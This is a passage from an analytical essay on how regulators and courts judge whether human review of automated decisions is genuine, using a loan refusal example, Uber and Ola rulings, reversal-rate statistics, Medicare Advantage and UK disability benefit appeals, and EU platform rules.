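A reviewer could understand the scoring model thoroughly but know little about lending, or the reverse. In its draft, the ICO emphasizes knowledge of the system and says reviewers should be trained and qualified to understand its outputs, limitations and risks. The AEPD also wants reviewers to have expertise in the subject, so only a health professional in the relevant specialty would review an automated diagnosis.

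How much a reviewer must know about the model is less clear. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects a general understanding of how it reaches its results, and suggests questions for testing this:

- Which inputs matter most, and how does the output change when they change?
- How often does the system make mistakes?
- Which groups is it more likely to flag?

It also asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm, which is probably the most important question for a fresh review. A reviewer who can judge whether a salary covers the repayments can decide the loan application with only a rough idea of how the model works. But they need to know that the model has no input for job contracts, or they may assume that the score already reflects the new job.

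In specialised fields, few people will understand both the field and the algorithm. The Dutch draft proposes a team in which the people who decide the case work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. A bank could do this cheaply by giving its reviewers an analyst to call.

Training should show staff examples of the system's wrong recommendations. The EDPS recommends this, citing research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. A bank could show its reviewers past refusals that were mistakenly based on someone else's debt.

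### Access to the full file

The ICO's draft tells organisations to give the reviewer the "original facts" as well as the data the system used. A credit file may contain only the entry "unpaid, 900 euros", so the reviewer needs the invoice or a reply from the company that reported the debt to find out whether the applicant owes the money.

The AEPD also includes how the organisation collected the data and what relevant context the system ignored. Such context can change what an entry means. For example, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that a system might treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address.

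An algorithm may use thousands of data points, and the Dutch authority warns that too many will overwhelm a reviewer. Asking the person for more information can also be intrusive, particularly if it concerns their health. The reviewer should therefore start with the points in dispute and the data that influenced the result, but should be able to open the whole file.

California's rule is weaker here because the reviewer must consider what the person submits but only "may" consider other sources of information about the decision. A person who doesn't know which entry counted against them could lose an appeal because neither they nor the reviewer looked at that entry.

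### Time

The AEPD gives the example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. Over eight hours, that is about 21 pages a minute, faster than anyone can read.

This is clearly too fast, but it is harder to say how much time would be enough. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to give a figure because the right amount depends on the decision. The EDPS compares confirming that a picture shows someone driving with judging from the same picture whether the driver is committing an offence, which takes longer.

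An organisation can estimate how long its own reviews should take by listing what a reviewer has to do. For the loan applicant, a plausible total is 40 minutes, with eight for reading the letter and the file, ten for checking the contract with the employer, seven for contacting the company that reported the bill, five for calculating whether the salary covers the repayments and ten for writing the reply. In three minutes, the reviewer could read the letter and perhaps glance at the score.

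Giving a reviewer too little time may have legal consequences. The Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned the tax office in a letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can weaken a person's contribution so much that the decision still counts as solely automated. The regulator applies the same standard of meaningful intervention to a person's part in the first decision and to a later review. If that is right, a bank that allows three minutes for a case like this one hasn't provided the required review.

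### Freedom from penalties for disagreeing

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zielenska cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

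A reviewer doesn't need a hostile manager to become cautious. Suppose the bank blames its staff equally for lending to someone who defaults and for turning away someone who would have repaid. If the applicant has a 0.80 chance of repaying, approving the loan turns out badly 20% of the time. Refusing it is a mistake 80% of the time, but the bank discovers only a share q of those mistakes. A reviewer who just wants to stay out of trouble will refuse whenever

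0.80 × q < 0.20

which is whenever the bank discovers less than a quarter of its wrong refusals. It will usually discover almost none, since refused applicants leave no repayment record. The reviewer is then safest refusing nearly everyone, even if the bank never punishes anyone for disagreeing with the system as such.

The Dutch draft is unclear on what to do about this. It says that reviewers shouldn't be punished for making a mistake, but also that they can still face consequences for incorrect decisions. Both can hold if the bank judges reviewers by how they reached a decision rather than by how the loan turned out. The bank would then criticise a reviewer who never opened the contract, even if the refusal was right, and wouldn't blame one who weighed it sensibly if the borrower later defaulted.

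Targets can have the same effect as penalties. The EDPS attributes much of the failure of human checks in Australia's Robodebt scheme to performance targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an invented example of an insurance intermediary that tells its staff not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Even with the legal power, training and time to change a decision, those staff won't give policyholders an honest review.

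### Uber and Ola

Dutch courts have had to decide whether people played a meaningful part in an automated decision. On 14 April 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whose accounts it had deactivated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber hadn't contested the claim, so the court didn't hear the company's account of what its staff had done.

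A month earlier, the same court had ruled for Uber in another case, which the company did contest. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud. It explained that software flagged suspicious behaviour, a specialist team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. The court accepted that these decisions weren't solely automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees had a real influence on the outcome, and described their part as "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about how it had made the automated decisions. In a parallel ruling, the court ordered Uber's rival Ola to explain automated decisions based on profiles of its drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud. That October,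 a Dutch court found that Uber still hadn't disclosed enough and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties.

Having two employees sign off on a decision does not ensure that either can see the relevant information or change the outcome. After the appeal ruling, a company that wants to rely on its reviewers should be ready to prove what they did in the particular case.

The regulator's case began separately, with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). It also found that Uber had failed to inform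 drivers properly. Uber has since stopped the violations.

According to the Dutch authority, staff played no part in the decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land, 2026).

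Uber has appealed and disputes part of this account. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. The two sides give contradictory accounts of permanent deactivation for low ratings, and the courts will have to decide which is right.

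The disagreement over temporary suspensions is less about what happened than about whether it was acceptable. Even a brief suspension stops a driver's income at once, and the driver can dispute it only afterwards. A later review doesn't make a prohibited decision lawful, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had told the tax office a year earlier.

The 2023 ruling is a more useful guide to what reviewers need than the fine, although the fine is the larger event. The ruling dealt with employees who had a procedure to follow, while the fine concerned decisions in which the authority found no human involvement.

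### What thorough review costs

If the bank gets 500 requests a week and spends three minutes on each, it needs 25 hours of staff time, which is less than one full-time job. At 40 minutes each, it needs about 333 hours, or nearly ten people working 35 hours a week. A manager may object that thorough review cancels the savings that justified automation.

Whether it does depends on how many people ask. Let t be the minutes a loan officer would need to decide an ordinary application, T the minutes for a review, and r the share of all applicants who request one. Leaving aside the cost of the system itself, review uses up the whole saving only if

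r × T ≥ t

Suppose the 500 requests come from 20,000 applications a week, so r is 2.5%, and an officer would need 20 minutes to decide each application. Deciding them all by hand would take about 6,667 hours. The reviews take 333 hours, or 5% of that. Half of all applicants would have to ask for a review before the reviews took the bank as many hours as deciding every application by hand.

The objection is stronger when the original decision takes a human very little time. If a moderator would need 30 seconds to judge a social media post and a proper review takes 40 minutes, automation no longer saves any time once 1.25% of people ask for a review. Many such decisions don't significantly affect anyone, though, so Article 22 doesn't require a review of them. Requests could also become more common now that a chatbot can write the letter. If 10% of the bank's applicants asked for a review, the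 bank would need 1,333 hours a week, which is still a fifth of the time it would take to decide every application by hand.

A bank can reduce reviewing time by splitting reviews into two stages. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on every request and can approve 150 of the 500 because the mistake is obvious or the new evidence is conclusive. The other 350 get a further 30 minutes. The total falls from 333 hours to 258. This is fair to applicants as long as the first stage can lead only to an approval. If reviewers could also confirm refusals after ten minutes, the bank would soon be tempted to decide most of the difficult cases that way.

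The bank can also make fewer wrong decisions. If 100 of the weekly requests come from people whose creditworthiness the model underestimates because their credit histories are short, fixing the model could save up to 67 hours of review a week. The EDPS worries that organisations will treat human oversight as a safety net and put off testing and improving their systems. Three-minute reviews encourage this because confirming a wrong refusal costs the bank almost nothing, whereas 40-minute reviews give it a financial reason to find the fault in the model.

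Some decisions would take little time to review. Sterling reports that Uber called its fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. At 40 minutes each, one person could have reviewed all of those cases in 84 hours, or about two weeks of work. Reviewing the temporary suspensions would have taken additional time. A small number of people affected may be a reason for a smaller fine, but it also makes it harder to explain why a company couldn't review each case.

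### Should review depend on a request?

All this assumes that someone asks for a review. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023), the legal scholars Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert argue that human intervention should be part of how an organisation governs its systems, not only a right for individuals to invoke. They also see it as a condition for the organisation to remain responsible for what those systems do.

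One reason to agree is that many people don't know about the right. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands were unaware that they could have a human intervene when a system decides about them, according to PPC Land. Another reason is that an applicant can't secure the conditions described above. Applicants can ask for a reviewer, but they can't find out whether that reviewer has 10 minutes or 40, or what happened to the last reviewer who approved a loan below the cut-off, so the organisation has to settle these things before the first request arrives.

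Lazcoz and De Hert point to the data protection impact assessment, in which the GDPR requires controllers to examine risky processing in advance. They consider it "crystal clear" that the regulation requires one for systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions. Under the EU's 2018 guidelines, controllers should also record in the assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage. A bank could add how many minutes a reviewer gets, what they may change and whom they can call. A regulator could then check this without waiting for a complaint.

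But organisations can neglect their duties as easily as individuals can overlook their rights, so duties of this kind need a regulator that asks for documentation. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens questioned the Dutch tax office in 2025, it counted more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for closer attention. The tax office reported human intervention for over three quarters of them, and the regulator told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. Fewer than 10% of the tools were used in a process for which the tax office had carried out an impact assessment.

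Having a human review every automated decision would remove most of the savings from automation, and a reviewer who sees thousands of unremarkable files will probably stop paying attention. Organisations could instead review a sample of uncontested decisions. The EDPS points out that this happens after the decisions have taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample, so it recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

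Lazcoz and De Hert argue persuasively that the organisation should guarantee the quality of review whether or not anyone complains. Individual requests are still necessary, because a reviewer who picks the loan applicant's file from a sample will find a 900-euro bill with no sign that anyone disputes it, and won't find the job contract unless the applicant has sent it.

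## How to tell whether a review was genuine

Suppose the applicant gets a second letter refusing the loan. The reviewer may have read the job contract and found the salary too low, or may have clicked "confirm" out of habit. The result is the same either way, so telling which happened takes other evidence. Some of it comes from the case itself, such as the reasons in the letter and the computer's log of the reviewer's work, and the rest comes from comparing many cases.

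### Written reasons

The reasons in the letter are usually the only evidence the applicant sees. A detailed reply can repeat everything the applicant said without answering it.

In the disability benefit case *TM v SSWP (PIP)* (2026), a woman with a painful, swollen arm had written that a basic shower and putting on simple clothes took her more than four hours. The lower tribunal quoted her and stated the law correctly, but then pasted the same seven paragraphs of findings under each of eight activities, from washing to planning a journey. The findings included her ability to shower unaided but not how long it took, although the law requires tribunals to consider whether a claimant can do each activity within a reasonable time. The Upper Tribunal judge sent the case to a new panel and had the decision published on the government's website as a general reminder about copying and pasting.

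Changing the main fact and seeing whether the reply would have to change too is a better check than looking only for mentions of the person's points. The tribunal's reasons mentioned the woman's points, but all seven paragraphs could have stayed as they were if she had written that she showered in ten minutes. The bank's sentence about 310 euros left over each month and repayments of 420 would be false for an applicant with a higher salary.

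Language models have made specific reasons weaker evidence of a genuine review. A bank can give a model the applicant's letter and the refusal and get a polite, detailed justification in seconds, even if nobody has reconsidered the decision. An outsider therefore has to compare the reasons with the file, for example by checking whether the reviewer had the salary and rent figures before deciding. Poor reasons don't prove that a review wasn't genuine either, since some careful reviewers write curt letters.

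### Logs

The bank's software can record which documents a reviewer opened, when and for how long. The ICO's draft guidance says organisations should keep a record of how the human reviewed the decision and use systems with an audit trail that shows the key points the original decision depended on. A company in Uber's position could use such records to show what its staff did.

Logs can show that a review was empty more reliably than they can show that it was thorough. If the reviewer never opened the job contract before confirming the refusal, they didn't weigh it. If the contract stayed on the screen for 12 minutes, the reviewer may have studied it or been away from the desk. An experienced reviewer may need only a few minutes, and the software may not record a phone call to the employer.

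The design of the software can also distort review times. If a reviewer must fill in a page to reverse a refusal but can confirm one with a click, reversals will take longer even when the reviewer reads every file equally carefully. Staff who know that the bank measures review times can also leave files open to make their reviews look longer.

The order of events is harder to fake. In a two-stage review, timestamps can confirm that the reviewer recorded a provisional estimate before opening the score, though they can't rule out that a colleague had already mentioned the score.

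### What a reversal rate hides

Organisations publish the reversal rate more often than any other figure. It is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Suppose 1,000 people contest refusals and 400 of those refusals are wrong.

| Reviewer | Refusals reversed | Errors corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 |
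| Reverses 40% at random | 400 | 160 | 240 | 520 |
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The perfect reviewer and the random reviewer both reverse 40% of decisions. The random reviewer produces fewer correct outcomes than one who never opens a file, although the 160 people whose wrong refusals are reversed are better off.

The reversal rate R depends on three things:

R = e × s + (1 − e) × f

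Here, e is the share of contested refusals that are wrong, s is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of sound refusals that the reviewer reverses by mistake. The perfect reviewer has s = 1 and f = 0, and the random one has s = f = 0.4. An organisation that knows only R can't work out e, s or f.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers reverse 20 of 1,000 refusals, the automated system may have made only 20 mistakes (e = 0.02) and the reviewers may have found them all. Or 400 refusals may have been wrong, and the reviewers corrected only 5% of them, leaving 380 people with a wrong result. The ICO's draft warns that frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the automated system, but not that rare ones may indicate a problem with the reviewers.

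The reversal rate also doesn't give the share of all refusals that are wrong, because the people who contest aren't a random sample. Say a bank refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. If 400 of those 500 contest, along with 600 of the other 9,500, a perfect reviewer will reverse 40% of contested refusals, although only 5% of all refusals were wrong. The reversal rate could instead be lower than the share of wrong refusals if the people wrongly refused don't know about the mistake or belong to groups that appeal less often, as in the property tax appeals in Chicago.

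Managers can also change the reversal rate without improving the reviews. They can raise it to make the bank look open-minded by approving the smallest loans, where a mistake costs little, or lower it to make the bank look accurate by settling strong complaints informally and leaving them out of the count. The bank might also count a partial change as a reversal, such as when an applicant asks for 10,000 euros and the reviewer offers 2,000.

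### Agreement between reviewers

A bank could give a sample of contested files to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. If the first reviewer has been confirming refusals out of habit and the second reads the files properly, the two reviewers should often disagree.

High agreement can mislead when reversals are rare. Two reviewers who each reverse a random 5% of refusals will agree on 90.5% of files, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

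kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

It is 0 for the two random reviewers. If they agreed on 95% of files instead, it would be about 0.47, which shows that they agree more often than they would by chance.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for example if both rely on the score of 0.64 or if the bank gave neither of them the contract. Managers can also raise agreement by telling everyone to follow the score. Disagreement isn't always a bad sign, because two conscientious people can reach different views on whether a new job makes up for a short credit history. It helps to have the two compare their reasons and find out whether one of them missed something.

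### Planted test cases

The most direct test is to put files with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A bank could invent an applicant who was refused because their credit file contains a debt belonging to someone with a similar name. It should also include correct refusals, since a reviewer who approves everyone would overturn every wrong one.

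The results give the bank s and f, which were missing from the reversal rate. It can then rearrange the formula:

e = (R − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewers reverse 10% of real contested refusals, half of the planted wrong ones (s = 0.50) and 2% of the planted sound ones (f = 0.02). Then the share of real contested refusals that were wrong is e = (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 0.17. Out of 1,000 people who contest, about 167 were wrongly refused, and the reviewers help only half of them. If a reviewer decides at random, s and f are equal, so the formula divides by zero and the reversal rate can't be used to estimate errors.

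The estimate is rough unless the bank plants many cases. If reviewers catch 25 out of 50 planted errors, their real success rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%, which would put e between about 0.13 and 0.23.

A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The bank can only plant mistakes it has thought of, and it needs cases with a known right answer. It can therefore plant a debt assigned to the wrong person much more easily than an error in how much weight a job contract was given, which is a matter of judgement. Easy test cases make the estimate of s too high, so the bank will underestimate how many real refusals were wrong. Reviewers may also recognise a fake applicant who never answers the phone, or a manager may warn them. Old cases that a court or ombudsman later corrected, with the names changed, would be more realistic.

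I think planted cases are still the best evidence of the five, because only they start from a known answer. The ICO's draft doesn't mention them, and an applicant can't arrange them. The published figures below are all reversal rates, which have the weaknesses described above.

### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for older and disabled Americans, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Much as in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, equal to roughly 9% of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials were never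 appealed.

Figures for 2025 come from a different set of reports, which insurers now have to publish. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. This doesn't show a fall from 80.7%, because the new figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also looked at Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and at plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace:

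| Type of plan | Appealed denials overturned, 2025 | Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | No |
| Federal marketplace | 43% | No |

The table only weakly supports the suggestion by the US health department's inspector general that automatic outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to review their own denials more carefully. The suggestion is plausible, because an insurer gains little by confirming a denial that an outsider will soon overturn. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without automatic outside review, and the three markets differ in their patients and treatments.

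Overturn rates also differ greatly between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in 2025, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene might have fairer reviewers, worse first decisions or more requests that arrive without the right documents. KFF mentions missing documents as a general explanation for high rates. If documents were missing, the first denial may have been reasonable given what the insurer had, and the reviewer approved the treatment because of new information.

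In the new reports, insurers must publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports granting 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. KFF notes that insurers use AI to assess requests, but neither set of figures separates automated denials from human ones. The figures show that many denials are overturned when challenged, but not whether software was responsible for those denials.

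### British benefits, reconsidered and then appealed

Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the disability benefit in the *TM* case, makes it possible to compare an organisation's own reviews with those of an outside body. Human case managers at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) make the first decision, so these figures aren't about automated decisions. A claimant who disagrees must ask the DWP to reconsider before appealing to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment from 2021 to 2025:

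| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% |
| Decisions overturned, out of those that a tribunal decided at a hearing | 65% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, out of all initial decisions | 3% |

In November 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, and the government answered 3% (UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026)). That figure is accurate, as is the 65% a critic could quote, but the 3% is a share of all assessments, including those of the roughly 80% of people who never asked for a reconsideration and whose cases a tribunal therefore had no chance to rule on.

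The 16% and 65% figures aren't quite comparable, so the gap between them isn't enough to show that the reconsiderations were a formality. Only about a third of people whose reconsideration was complete went on to appeal, and they may have had the strongest cases. It is fairer to follow the same group throughout. Of every 1,000 completed reconsiderations, about 160 changed the award. About 340 led to an appeal, and of these, the DWP later gave way in about 65 and a tribunal overturned the decision in about 150. These rough numbers, worked out from rounded percentages, suggest that more decisions changed after the DWP's review than during it.

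That would be excusable if the tribunals had mostly seen new evidence. The DWP records one main reason for each reversal, and a minister released the unpublished data, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024):

| Recorded reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2019 | January to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 43% | 37% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 41% | 56% |
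| New documents | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 6% |

New documents hardly mattered in the 2023 reversals. In more than half, the tribunal had much the same facts as the DWP but judged them differently. The DWP's reviewers may have deferred to the first decision, or the tribunal may simply have disagreed with them. Some of these reversals may also have depended partly on what the claimant said, since the DWP records only one reason per case.

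The oral evidence is more telling, because a reviewer can often get it by phoning the claimant. In 2019 the DWP began contacting claimants for more evidence where it thought this appropriate, and the share of all PIP reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The timing suggests that asking questions made the reviews more effective, though other things may have changed that year. The share has since fallen back and was 26% in the three months to April 2026. (It is higher than the 16% above because it includes disputes about other PIP decisions, such as reviews of existing awards.)

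The rate can also jump for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. In July 2021 it rose sharply because many people were disputing refusals over forms they hadn't returned in time. Those refusals were presumably easier to put right than ones based on a disagreement about someone's health.

More recent figures for all social security appeals are similar. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals dealt with 31,000 cases from April to June 2026. They decided 65% of these at a hearing, and in 60% of the cases decided at a hearing they revised the original decision in the claimant's favour.

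### Complaints to online platforms

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok at least six months to complain, free of charge, if the platform removes or restricts their post or account. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also send the complainant a reasoned decision and mention the option of going to an independent dispute body. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article sets no fixed deadline for deciding complaints, and supervision is a looser requirement than having a person read each one.

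The Act also makes platforms publish how many complaints they received, how they decided them, the median time this took and how often they reversed their decisions. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed nearly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. As with PIP, the people who went to an outside body had chosen to pursue their complaints further, so the difference doesn't prove that the platforms' own reviews were careless.

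The platform figures are more relevant to automated decisions than the American or British ones because software makes most moderation decisions and platforms must tell users whether they used automation. But the Commission's total doesn't separate complaints about automated decisions from the rest. A reversal rate of 30% is also weak evidence that the platforms reversed the right decisions. Outsiders could learn more if platforms gave researchers a random sample of complaints, including rejected ones, to decide again.

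Some of these decisions may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) don't rule out that even a recommender system's choice of what to show someone could count as a decision under that article if the consequences were serious.

### Duties to reply in writing

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 11, a platform that suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay for work must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must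 also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing or abandoning the automated system.

Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system took or supported, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee approve the system's suggestion. It also gives the worker two documents to compare, the platform's original reasons and its later reply. If the reply repeats the reasons word for word and ignores what the worker wrote in between, that is good evidence that the review wasn't genuine.

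Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, workers there generally cannot rely on Article 11 against a private company until the national law is in place.

| Rule | What the person receives | Deadline | Evidence beyond the individual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A precise and substantiated written reply | Two weeks | Not covered by the article |
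| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A reasoned decision | "Without undue delay" | Published complaint figures, required elsewhere in the Act |
| UK GDPR, as interpreted in the ICO's draft | A response to the request | One month, or three in complex cases | The organisation should record how the human reviewed the decision and monitor outcomes |

The British government has rejected a fixed deadline for benefit reconsiderations. In September 2026 a minister said decision-makers should avoid delay but take more time if they need further evidence (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). For new PIP claims, the median reconsideration took 43 days in April 2026. The concern is reasonable, since a reviewer who has only two weeks may send a confident reply without waiting for a doctor's letter. But without a deadline, a claimant can't easily tell a careful review from a file that nobody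 has opened. A deadline that the reviewer can extend by explaining what evidence is missing, as in the ICO's draft, would deal with both problems.

### Automated recruitment in 2027

Regulators can demand records that the people affected never see. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027, in which national data protection authorities investigate the same subject, will cover automated decisions in recruitment. The authorities will examine tools that screen job candidates, including AI tools, focusing on candidates' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their related right of access to information.

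Recruitment is a good choice because the other evidence there is poor. Rejected candidates rarely learn why they were turned down, so few will contest the result, and a reversal rate would be based on a handful of cases. The employer also never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

The announcement doesn't mention the quality of human reviews. But employers will often say that a recruiter made the final choice, and the authorities can test this by asking how many of the tool's rejections recruiters opened and how many they changed. National authorities can decide whether to take part in the action, which will start in 2027.
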